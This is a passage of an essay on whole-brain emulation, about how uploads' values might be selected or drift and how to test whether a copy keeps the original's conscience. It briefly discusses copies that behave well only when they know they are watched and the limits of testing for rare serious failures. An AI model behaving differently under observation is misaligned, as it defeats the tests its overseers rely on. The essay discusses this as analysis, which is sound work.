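Some people might already be willing to be deleted if their copies carried on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. As he partly admits, this is weak support, because a worker facing deletion has to be content with the survival of her sister copies, which are not continuations of her. His better example is a soldier willing to die for her country, who might be willing to do so many times over if another copy took up her projects and commitments.

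Selection can also encourage deliberate changes to individuals. In another of Shulman's examples, an upload that cares only about its own future selves is about to split into two copies. It cares about both equally, so it would like each copy to do the same and has a reason to alter them so that they do.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that devotion on this scale is expensive and mostly unnecessary. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and detecting and removing the differences may be expensive. Copies deleted after an hour can't pass on much of what they learn. He argues that contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation. For example, an upload could agree before copying that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and this would need much less selection than loyalty to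 a superorganism.

If Hanson is right, the most devoted lineages might grow no faster than the others. But a copy may not feel bound by an agreement made before it existed, as Durham found in *Permutation City*. An employer could solve this problem by enforcing the agreement and ending the copy whether or not it consented. Lineages that accepted this willingly would still be cheaper to employ than those that had to be forced, so some selection for willingness would remain.

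### The people Hanson expects to be copied

Hanson expects employers to copy very few people. In his forecast, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each consisting of all the copies of one human. These originals would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects uploads to be smart, determined, conscientious, agreeable, religious and often married, and to get up early, because these traits go with productivity. They might work 12 hours of each subjective day. Most would be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. He thinks uploads would regard the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember rather than as a death.

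He also predicts that upload societies would return to something like farmers' values. In his account of history, farming made people stricter than their foraging ancestors, and wealth has since allowed many of us to drift back towards foragers' attitudes. Uploads would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, so that drift would reverse. They would care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, travel, leisure and variety, though their attitudes to sex would stay relaxed. He expects most uploads to be past 50 in subjective age, and therefore less inclined to lie and commit crimes. They might strike us as rather upright, though we might find some of their opinions about death alarming.

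Hanson's predictions combine selection, individual change and the pressure of a culture in which everyone else already accepts spurs. If employers copy only conscientious people, the population becomes conscientious without anyone changing. Poverty could also change a person's own values, for example by making someone easy-going strict. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a reader objected that copies of humans may not want a short life and that Hanson expects them to be unusually rational. Hanson answered that he was assuming cultural adaptation more than rationality.

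Reason's reviewer has a similar doubt about spurs. He thinks their unwillingness to end could be a huge source of conflict, although he concedes that would-be rebels might not have enough computing time to organise. The objection is strongest for the first generation, since later generations would descend mainly from uploads that didn't rebel.

Caplan argues that Hanson doesn't take selection seriously enough. Hanson often reasons that uploads will do what humans usually do, since they are copies of humans. But he also says that employers will choose a tiny, untypical sample of people to copy. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, much of what Hanson says about love, status and religion among uploads would be wrong, because he bases it on people nobody would copy. Hanson could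 fairly answer that heads of state and Olympic champions are rarely humble, and that very docile people may be bad at difficult jobs. But he would then have to explain why such ambitious people would accept subsistence wages and frequent deletion.

Caplan also disputes the link between poverty and conservative values. He says that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, because richer people tend to be more socially liberal and more economically conservative. Comparing uploads to farmers is also a problem because farmers' poverty included hunger, disease and failed harvests, whereas Hanson says that his uploads need suffer neither hunger nor sickness. If those dangers made farmers strict, an upload with low wages and a pleasant virtual flat might not become strict.

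Hanson's forecast also depends on emulations arriving while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he estimated that ordinary progress in software would take two to four centuries to produce human-level AI. AI has advanced much faster than that since he wrote, but human emulation has not. If employers can get cheap AI workers first, they may have little reason to copy anyone for labour, and there might be little of this kind of selection. Slower speeds and fewer copies would also remove much of the pressure on individuals. An upload that a family kept running at ordinary speed out of love would face far fewer of these risks.

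### Choosing the first person to upload

If values survive the transfer, choosing whom to upload is one way to choose the upload's values. In *Uploading Brain into Computer: Whom to Upload First?*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that an emulation starts with exactly the original's personality and values and that its own experiences then shape it. They think it will inevitably become superintelligent, so they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like.

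They would look for a compassionate volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They would exclude people with brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, people with convictions for violence, and the project's researchers and their relatives. Applicants would first write a short essay, then sit a deliberately tedious series of tests, and finally live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. If possible, the project would upload several people at once, preferably AI safety researchers, in case one of them behaved badly.

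The long stay is the most sensible part of the plan, since few people can keep up an act in daily life for a year. But it would show how the candidates behaved as mortals among equals, and the upload might not be mortal or have equals. An upload that dislikes conflict may be less likely to seize power, but it may also give in more easily to whoever controls its hardware. Feygin and colleagues themselves think it highly probable that an immortal mind would turn malicious at some point, in which case even a perfect choice of candidate would only delay the problem.

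Shulman also wants people to select, test and cultivate early emulations carefully, because the first lineages could have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. If a few benevolent lineages learned to coordinate before competition became fierce, they might be able to restrain it.

### Who approves of uploading

Nobody knows who would volunteer to be uploaded, and some writers on AI safety fear that callous people would be the most eager. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this among 1,007 English-speaking adults. The participants filled in questionnaires about disgust and antisocial traits and judged 12 dilemmas about harming one person to save others. They then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functioning to a computer, his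 body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the machine. The participants rated how far they approved of his actions.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that people with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and impulsiveness, would approve more. The link was weak and stopped being significant after a small adjustment to the statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative pursuit of self-interest, and found a more robust link. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and they described it as exploratory, so the finding needs a new test.

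The simple correlations also make the contrast between the two traits look smaller. Approval of uploading had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism and 0.15 with psychopathy. Both are weaker than its correlations with utilitarian answers to the dilemmas (0.26) and sensitivity to sexual disgust (−0.32). If the scores follow a bell curve, someone more approving of uploading than 98 per cent of people would, on average, be more Machiavellian than about 64 per cent of them.

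Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that their results support the fear that antisocial people would be the ones to adopt uploading. This goes too far, because they measured approval of a scientist in a story. Someone can think that he did nothing wrong and still not want to join him. The study also can't show who would be able to pay, whom a selection committee would accept, or how a Machiavellian person would behave after a century as software. The participants were users of a paid survey website, and the researchers warn that they may have been more curious and open-minded than most people. An attitude survey provides a little evidence about who might volunteer, but none about whether uploading would change them.

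### Who should judge the change

People often approve of how they have changed. A man who used to sneer at his brother's religion may be ashamed of it at 50, and most of us would trust the older man over the younger. Someone could defend an upload's new values in the same way. If it has thought about them for three hundred years and prefers them, it may have matured in ways none of us has had time to. Hanson makes a similar plea for a whole society of uploads. He says most of them would think it good to be what they are, and he asks readers to try to see their world as they would before disowning them as descendants.

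An upload's approval of its own changes is weak evidence that they were good, because the changes may also have altered its judgment. The upload that turned down her guilt will not feel guilty about having done so. A society that has copied only contented people will report that it is content, but this tells us little about whether its members have good lives. Approval at each stage doesn't help much either, since an upload could agree to every small step over a thousand years and end up with values it would have found disgusting on its first day. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warns against a similar mistake about history. Past evolution may have led to things we value partly by luck, and even if it didn't, the trend might not continue.

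The earlier self is not a neutral judge either. At 20, the man would have been horrified to learn that he would one day admire his brother's faith. His horror would not have shown that the change was bad, because he had not yet sat with his brother through their mother's last illness.

Unlike the rest of us, an upload could wake a copy of itself saved on its first day and explain why its values had changed. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes. If the first-day copy heard what had happened since and came to agree, that would be some evidence that the later self had learned something. If it agreed only after someone gave it the same edit the later self had received, its agreement would not be evidence of learning.

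## Whether someone whose morals have changed is still the same person

If an upload's values and character drift for a century, her old friends might complain that she isn't the same person any more. Some might only mean that she has become so hard and impatient that they barely recognise her. Others might mean that the woman they knew has gone and somebody else now has her memories. Philosophers call the first a change in qualitative identity and the second a break in numerical identity.

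Whether the upload is the same person with different morals or someone else would matter to her family. If she is the same person, they can be angry with her and she still owes whatever she borrowed, but if someone else has replaced her, they ought to mourn her.

### Locke's prince and Jim the accountant

In the 17th century John Locke argued that memory makes someone the same person over time. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body, bringing with it the prince's awareness of his past life. Locke thought everyone would see that the resulting man was the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions. On this view, an upload that remembered the original person's life would still be that person however cruel it became, but a copy that kept the person's conscience and none of their memories would be someone else.

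Most people seem to give more weight to the conscience. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) adapted a story from an earlier experiment about a man called Jim who needs a brain transplant. In their version, Jim is an accountant who damages his brain in a car crash in 2049, and surgeons replace the damaged parts with stock tissue. Each of 148 Americans read one of five endings and then rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

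The average was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he had lost all his memories from before the accident and when he had lost all his desires. It reached 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, so that he couldn't judge right from wrong or feel for people who were suffering. That was the only version in which people on average leaned towards saying he was no longer Jim, and even then by less than one point past neutral.

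In three further experiments, people rated long lists of traits. One group of 209 imagined pills that each removed a single trait for good, and rated how much each would change the person who took it. Another group of 318 imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and said which traits would go with it. The last group, of 79, imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how far each change in him altered his "true self". Moral traits had the highest average every time:

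| Kind of trait | Pill (0–100) | Soul in a new body (1–7) | Friend after 40 years (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 4.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | not rated | 45.3 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 4.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.1 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.4 | 29.7 |

People who didn't believe in souls ranked the traits in the same order as people who did. In the remaining experiment, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and chose which trait in each pair was more likely to have survived. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and intelligence in 38 per cent. They picked even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, more often than creativity, the most popular non-moral trait.

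The averages combine widely differing ratings for different memories. People thought that losing cherished memories of time spent with one's parents would change a person by 53 per cent, but losing memories of commuting by only 22 per cent. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent, and losing the ability to recognise celebrities 19 per cent. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly because they connect us to other people. If so, the experiments don't entirely refute Locke, since the memories that connect us to our families are among those he would have wanted to keep.

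The experimenters decided what Jim had lost, so his case can't show what an upload would lose. The results suggest how people might react to one, though. If a copy made only from the wiring of a woman's brain remembered every promise but no longer minded making her husband cry, her friends might find it harder to accept than a kind copy that had forgotten them.

### Families who have watched someone change

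Jim is imaginary, but many families have seen dementia change someone they love. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people from online support groups. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 114 had Alzheimer's. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects muscle control.

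The relatives rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. They described the three diseases as about equally disabling in daily life, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Among otherwise similar patients, each additional standard deviation of moral change predicted a drop of about 0.73 standard deviations in how much a patient seemed like the same person. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had almost none (−0.03).

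The finding about memory is less secure than it looks. In a separate model of the Alzheimer's patients, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each relative also rated both the patient's morals and how much the patient seemed like a stranger. A wife exhausted by years of her husband's illness may answer both questions harshly. The researchers tested whether a worsening relationship might make the patient seem like someone else. That explanation fitted the data less well than theirs, but a single survey can't rule it out.

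In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger says that damage to the moral faculties can leave a person "unrecognizable", which seems the right word for what the relatives reported. But a woman who finds her husband unrecognizable usually still signs his hospital forms and thinks that he is her husband.

### Different, or gone

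In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom made a similar objection to this whole line of research. They argued that people who say Jim is no longer the same person mean only that he is very different, not that he has literally become someone else, who would need a new passport and wouldn't owe Jim's debts.

In Lithuanian, *tas pats* means the very same individual and *toks pats* means one just like him. When researchers in Lithuania spelled out this difference, people became more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. The study was about memory, but English speakers may also confuse the two meanings when they think about conscience.

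In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) replied to Starmans and Bloom by asking people about their duties. Most of us think we owe our mothers things that we don't owe strangers, simply because they are our mothers. So anyone who really believed that a person was no longer their mother should feel released from those duties.

In one study, 290 Americans each thought of someone close to them, such as a sister or husband, then read about a mad scientist who kidnaps this person and a stranger and swaps their brains. The two patients think and act as before in one version, lose all their memories in another, and lose their conscience in a third. When the patients were unchanged, 18 per cent of participants said that neither was really their relative, compared with 32 per cent when the patients lost their memories and 40 per cent when they lost their conscience.

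The participants then learned that both patients were dying and that there was only enough medicine for one. Among those whose relative had lost their conscience, 23 per cent chose to save neither patient, compared with 5 per cent after memory loss and 7 per cent after no change. But those who saved neither may not have been thinking about identity. In the story, the patients without a conscience felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture people they used to care about. A woman might refuse to save such a brother because he now frightens her, while still being sure that he is her brother. Even when the relative had lost their conscience, two thirds of participants saved the patient with the relative's brain.

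Everett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 288 new participants, who had to decide whether to take one of the patients home and nurse them until they died. This time, the loss of conscience did not significantly affect whether participants thought the patient was their relative. It made them less willing to take anyone home, but this effect was not significantly larger than that of memory loss. The researchers could not explain why the earlier result did not recur.

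They still think people have both kinds of identity in mind, and that the two may be impossible to separate completely. In Derek Parfit's theory, for example, survival depends on how strongly a later person is connected to an earlier one through memories, attitudes and dispositions, which is a matter of degree. But Everett and colleagues say they are studying what people believe about identity, and that people may be mistaken. If 40 per cent of Americans think a man without a conscience is no longer their brother, that might affect how they treat him, but it doesn't settle whether he is their brother.

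### Changing for the worse

The best-known real case of changed character is Phineas Gage, a railway worker. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head, and afterwards his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In the usual story, a responsible man became impulsive and foul-mouthed. Historians have since questioned that story, and the British Psychological Society describes a reappraisal in which he recovered impressively. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia asked whether people would react the same way if Gage's character had improved.

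Tobia wrote two versions of a story about a man named Phineas who changes after an accident. The change is equally large in both, but in one he becomes better and in the other he becomes worse. To make clear that he was asking about numerical identity, Tobia added two characters, Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person, and Bart, who thinks that the man after the accident is someone else. Participants agreed with Bart more when Phineas had changed for the worse. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* (2016), Tobia concludes that these judgments depend on the direction of a change as well as on its size.

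The experiment about meeting a friend after 40 years shows a hint of the same pattern. The seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel or selfish, scored about 65 on average, and the seven for the better, such as becoming honest or generous, scored about 60. The gap is small, and nobody checked that the good and bad changes were equally large.

It is hard to see how numerical identity could depend on whether someone's character improves or worsens. If a big enough change of character replaces one person with another, becoming much kinder should do it too, not only becoming much crueller. People may judge the two changes differently because they believe in a good "true self", so that someone who improves seems to be becoming who they really were. Strohminger and Nichols cite earlier research in which people's own moral views affected which changes they attributed to someone's true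 self. An upload that lost its religious faith might therefore seem closer to its true self to its atheist friends, but like a different person to those who had shared its faith.

A copy that woke up gentler than the original would be no more faithful than one that woke up crueler by the same amount, but people would probably welcome it, and few would ask whether the copying had gone wrong. The changed person's own attitude might also affect whether people judge them to be the same person. According to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's paper, the commentator Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might be readier to count the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his new character. An upload that had edited itself would often embrace its new character.

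### Debts after a brain swap

Losing a sense of humour doesn't break an obligation to anyone, but a promise usually gives another person a claim on whoever made it. Locke tied identity to accountability for this reason. Tobia and Strohminger both later worked on a study of what happens to such claims, *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told 289 Americans about a compassionate person who borrows $10,000 from a bank and gets a speeding ticket on the way home. She then has a brain injury and the same kind of operation as Jim. (For half of the participants, the patient was a man.) Afterwards she has either forgotten how to swim or lost her conscience.

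People thought that losing her conscience changed who she was far more than forgetting how to swim. But 87 per cent said she still had to repay the loan and 92 per cent said she still had to pay the ticket, and it made no difference whether she had lost her conscience or her ability to swim. This is good evidence for Starmans and Bloom, since people who say that someone has become a different person apparently still hold her to her debts. Their judgement is also sensible, because otherwise a borrower could get out of debt by becoming callous. She may have lost her commitment to the promise, because she no longer treats it as settled, but she is still obliged to keep it.

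In their next experiment, Protzko and colleagues separated mind from body. Jane owes $2,000 from a loan, a promise to a charity or a tax penalty. After a car crash, surgeons put her brain into Anne's body and Anne's into hers. Participants decided how much the bank should take from the account each woman had before the operation. Of the 257 who thought that somebody should pay, half took the full amount from Jane's account and 21 per cent took it all from Anne's. The researchers found no clear difference between the promise and the other debts.

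They counted the first group as "body-followers", assuming that Jane's old account now belongs to her body. But someone who thinks Jane has moved into Anne's body could also choose Jane's account, since Jane opened it and the money is hers. The question about prison in a later survey of 1,500 people is clearer. John has a 20-month sentence to serve when he and Adam swap brains. Of those who understood the story, 41 per cent would send only the man with John's brain to prison, and 11 per cent only the man with John's body. Most of the others divided the sentence or cancelled it.

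Better-educated people were somewhat more likely to think that obligations follow the mind, yet 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more likely than the public to assign a fine or a work contract to the body. Perhaps they were thinking about enforcement, since it is much easier to check a face or a fingerprint than to prove whose mind is inside. Protzko says in *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) that lawyers may have to decide such questions if anyone ever uploads a mind.

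A brain swap leaves two living bodies, but uploading leaves one at most. If the scan destroys the original body, someone who consistently holds that debts follow the body would presumably claim the money from the dead woman's estate, while someone who holds that debts follow the mind would claim it from the upload. If the scan is non-destructive, the original keeps both her body and her mind, so neither has any reason to release her from the debt. They would disagree only about whether the copy owes the money too.

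### One promise and two people who remember making it

Suppose the daughter who promised to visit her father every Sunday has a non-destructive scan on a Friday. Her father expects one visitor that Sunday, but both the daughter and her upload now remember making the promise.

We can't use memory to decide between them because they both have it. They also can't both be numerically the same person as the woman who made the promise. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* explains that each would then be the same person as the other, so one could not die while the other lived on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo et al., 2025) reports that some supporters of emulation conclude that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person.

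The original clearly still owes the visit, because she made the promise and a brain scan doesn't release her from it any more than an X-ray would.

The copy has a reasonable case that she owes nothing. She did not exist when the original promised to visit their father, and we don't normally think that one person's promise can bind another. But unlike a child who inherits a parent's debts, the copy remembers deciding to make the promise, and she loves her father for the same reasons the original does. If the copying was faithful, she will feel bound by the promise, and she would be ashamed to learn that he had waited all afternoon and nobody came. Their father is owed one visit, and it seems best for the original to make it, or for the copy to go if the original can't.

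Other promises would work differently. A debt of £500 needs paying only once, and it would be unfair to collect it from a copy who woke up with no money while the original kept the house. If they had divided the savings, they could divide the debt as well. But if the woman had promised to keep a friend's secret, both of them would have to keep it. The friend would be no better off if only one of them stayed silent, and staying silent is no harder for the copy than for the original.

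The two women can't rearrange the Sunday visits between themselves, because the promise was made to their father. They might think it fair to alternate weeks, but he may want the daughter who can sit at his table rather than the one on a screen. He may also want to see both, though nobody has promised him that. He could also release one of them from the promise without releasing the other.

Copying also causes trouble when the person copied is the one who was promised something. If a neighbour owes the daughter £100, scanning her doesn't make him owe £200. He can settle the debt by paying the original, unless the two women have agreed otherwise. A promise to sit with her whenever she was ill and afraid would be a harder case. The copy will remember the promise and want his company as much as the original does. He never agreed to look after two people, so he might stay away from the copy without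 breaking his word, but she would still feel abandoned.

Parfit imagined a case in which a man's ideals change after he receives a promise, though he is never copied. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a great deal of land and plans to give it to the peasants. He commits to this in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to when he is older. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband can't release her from it.

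In *Gauging Personal Identity*, an article on an LSE blog, Tobia notes that Parfit himself doesn't claim the young and the older husband are numerically different people. Tobia also suspects that the case is persuasive partly because the husband seems to have changed for the worse. This is easy to believe, because if a selfish young man had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and had become generous by 50, few of us would want her to keep the promise.

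If someone had saved a copy of the young nobleman, his wife could wake it and ask what to do. It would presumably tell her to keep her promise. Her husband could fairly object that the copy never married her and has no claim to the land. She would then have to decide whether she made the promise to her husband, who can release her from it, or for the sake of the ideals he held then, which only the copy still has.

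## How to test whether a copy has the original's conscience

In Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), Martin Seymour is an Australian journalist living in Tehran with his young son, Javeed. Martin's wife has died in a car accident, and he has terminal cancer. He asks Nasim Golestani, who runs a virtual-reality gaming company, to make a proxy of him that Javeed can keep meeting inside the game. Nasim can't copy a whole brain, so she scans Martin's while prompting him with images and memories, then uses the results to build a partial model called a side-load. The reviewer for the science-fiction magazine *Strange Horizons* explains that Martin wants his son to grow up according to his wishes, and that even his closest friends in Iran have different values. A proxy with Martin's voice and memories but someone else's conscience would therefore be no use to him.

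Martin tests the proxy before he trusts it. He enters the game disguised as Javeed and does something wrong to see how the proxy will treat the boy. It overreacts, and Martin is appalled. *Egan: Zendegi*, a post by the blogger Wyrd Smythe, quotes the novel's last line, "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

Martin's test has two good features. It showed how the proxy handled a child's bad behaviour, which a father has to deal with all the time, whereas a calm answer to a question about discipline would have told Martin very little. He also made sure the proxy didn't recognise him, because if it had known its maker was watching, it might have been gentle for his benefit and harsh with Javeed later.

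But Martin ran the test only once, and he compared the proxy with the father he believed himself to be. He was frightened and dying, and might have snapped at the boy too. To find out, someone else would have had to disguise themselves as Javeed and misbehave in the same way in front of Martin. If he had also lost his temper, the proxy would have been a faithful copy of a man who was less patient than he thought. Martin could still have decided that even a faithful copy was unfit to look after his son.

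Researchers would find it harder to disguise a test from a full upload, which would know what it was and expect to be tested. If it found a lost wallet in its first week, it might well suspect that the researchers had planted it. They would learn more by watching how the upload treated its friends over several months, though they would have to give up control over what happened.

### Using tests to decide how much of the brain to model

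Martin tested his proxy after Nasim built it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, want tests to guide the building as well. An emulation calculates the brain's activity in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computing, but a step that is too long can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. The builders must also decide how precisely to store the strength of each synapse and how much of the cells' chemistry to include. Each of these choices affects the cost, and nobody knows beforehand which savings are harmless.

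Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests and suggest that builders choose the details that give the best match within their budget. Some tests would compare firing patterns in the model and the living brain. Others are ordinary psychological tests of memory, attention, planning and language, along with questions about the person's own past. The aim is always to match the original, not to score high, so an emulation of a dyslexic man should be dyslexic. By the same reasoning, an emulation of a man who cheats at cards should also cheat, and if the builders accidentally made it honest, they would need to correct that error.

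Builders may save money by leaving out whatever nobody tests. Linssen and Koene mention social cognition and helpful behaviour only briefly, in a long list consisting mostly of ability tests. If leaving out one slow-acting chemical would cut the computing bill by a tenth without affecting memory, language or planning, builders under pressure to lower their prices would leave it out, even if it was what made the original feel guilty. The patients with frontal damage whom Koenigs and colleagues studied would probably have passed most of the tests on a list like Linssen and Koene's. Moral tests therefore have to be included from the beginning, because builders would decide what to leave out before anyone had met the upload.

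Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality at different prices, and they worry that the cheaper ones might be prone to mental disorders. A customer would complain if the process had damaged his memory, but he might not mind damage to his conscience, and his family would be the ones to object.

Builders could also run the same emulation at two levels of detail and compare the two versions, even if the original is dead. If the version with the shorter time step was noticeably less willing to lie, the longer step was too crude. If both versions behaved alike, the builders would learn less, because the comparison would not reveal a chemical missing from both.

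Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. They recommend giving it right after the upload, because leaving a biological body behind could itself change someone's personality, desires and goals.

### Scoring a copy against the person's own consistency

Nobody answers every question the same way twice. A woman who says in May that most people can be trusted may say in June that you can't be too careful, though nothing important about her has changed. It would be unfair to expect a copy to match her May answers better than she can match them herself, so researchers ask her the same questions twice, usually about two weeks apart, and use her own consistency as the standard:

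normalised accuracy = share of her first answers that the copy matches ÷ share of them that she repeats

If the original repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later and the copy matches 68 per cent of her first answers, the copy's normalised accuracy is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the copy predicted her first answers as well as her own later answers did. A score of 0.85 does not mean that the copy contains 85 per cent of her. Because the score is an average over all the questions, a copy that was wrong about her taste in music could score the same as one that was wrong about whether she would hit a child.

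An imperfect copy can score higher than a perfect one. The honest shopper who gives back extra change 95 times out of 100 would match her own earlier behaviour on 90.5 per cent of occasions. An exact copy would match her just as often and score 1. A copy that never kept the money would match her on 95 per cent of occasions and score 0.95 ÷ 0.905, or about 1.05. A copy can therefore score higher by being more honest than she is, because always guessing someone's most likely action is the best way to predict them.

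To catch this error, a tester has to compare how often the original and the copy lapse. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that over long periods the copy should give each possible response as often as the person would. He calls this standard climate fidelity. A climate model can similarly be right about how often it rains in April without predicting whether it will rain on the 14th.

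Brunet also points out that the result depends on who is judging. A stranger, a colleague and a spouse know different things about someone, and the spouse also knows how he came to be the way he is. Brunet starts from how often a judge can tell the person and the copy apart:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × share of correct judgements − 1|

If a wife identifies the copy correctly in 70 of 100 conversations, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If she can only guess, she will be right about half the time, so the score will be close to 1. If she is wrong every time, the score is 0, because she can evidently tell the two apart and has mixed up the labels.

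Asking a wife to tell the copy from her husband makes good use of what families know, but it doesn't test conscience alone. She might recognise the copy by a slightly wrong laugh, even if she has no complaint about how it treats people. It would be better to show her accounts, written in the same style, of what her husband and the copy each did in the same awkward situations, and ask her which was which.

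### Choices that are rare and serious

Averages are least useful for the choices that matter most. Most people will never poison anyone, and a copy that would do so once in a thousand opportunities could pass almost any test. Suppose testers give it 300 chances to do something terrible and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would still get through all 300 with a probability of

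0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A copy with a 1 per cent failure rate that met one such temptation a month would have about a 70 per cent chance of giving in at least once within ten years.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a run without failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. Testers would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. The trials would have to be independent and resemble the real temptation, and the copy would have to believe that each one was real. Normalised accuracy doesn't help, because the copy scores a perfect 1 if neither it nor the original does anything terrible during the test.

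With an upload, testers could at least restore the same saved state before each trial, so that it never remembered earlier trials. But if they ran one scene 30,000 times, they would learn mostly about that scene. If the upload was conscious, they would also be making it live through something dreadful 30,000 times, much as the clone in *Permutation City* keeps reliving his crime.

A better test uses choices that the original finds difficult. If a woman would refuse a bribe under almost any circumstances, a copy with a slightly weaker conscience would refuse it too, and the test would miss the difference. If she is evenly torn between telling a friend an unwelcome truth and sparing his feelings, a small change in what she cares about could reduce how often she tells the truth from half the time to a third, and a few hundred trials would reveal that. Koenigs's experiment fits this idea, since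 the patients' brain damage affected their judgments only in the hard cases. A tester would still have to assume that a copy that chose as the original does in difficult cases would also be reliable in terrible ones, which is plausible but not certain.

### How well side-loads of real people do

Nobody can run these tests on an upload, but researchers have made side-loads of thousands of living people, which they often call digital twins. They give a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, information a person has told them about himself and instruct it to answer new questions as he would.

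In a study they first released in 2024 and have since rerun with a newer model, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each had a spoken interview of about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for the story of their life and their views on society. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells this kind of simulation.)

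| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Average error in the games (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the best simulations have a normalised accuracy of about 0.92 (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Much of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual, because giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3 per cent of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answers and the person's own the simulations closed. Simulations based on the interview alone closed half of it, and those based on the interview and surveys together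 closed about two thirds.

The study's best-known figure comes from its first version, which used an older model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the interview-based agents matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as consistently as people matched their own. The current version's figure is about 87 per cent, so two years of progress in language models seem to have made little difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the current version leaves out 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

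Park and colleagues also tested whether each simulation resembled its own person in particular. For 200 people, they compared it with a generic simulation that was given no information about anyone. Simulations given only basic facts about the person agreed with the generic one 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent. Those given the person's interview and surveys had begun to reflect the individual, agreeing with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent.

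The Twin-2K-500 dataset allows a similar test with written answers instead of interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including 19 personality tests, measures of cognitive ability and classic experiments in behavioural economics. Their digital twins matched about 72 per cent of their answers. Dividing that by the rate at which people repeated their own answers gives 0.88, which implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of them.

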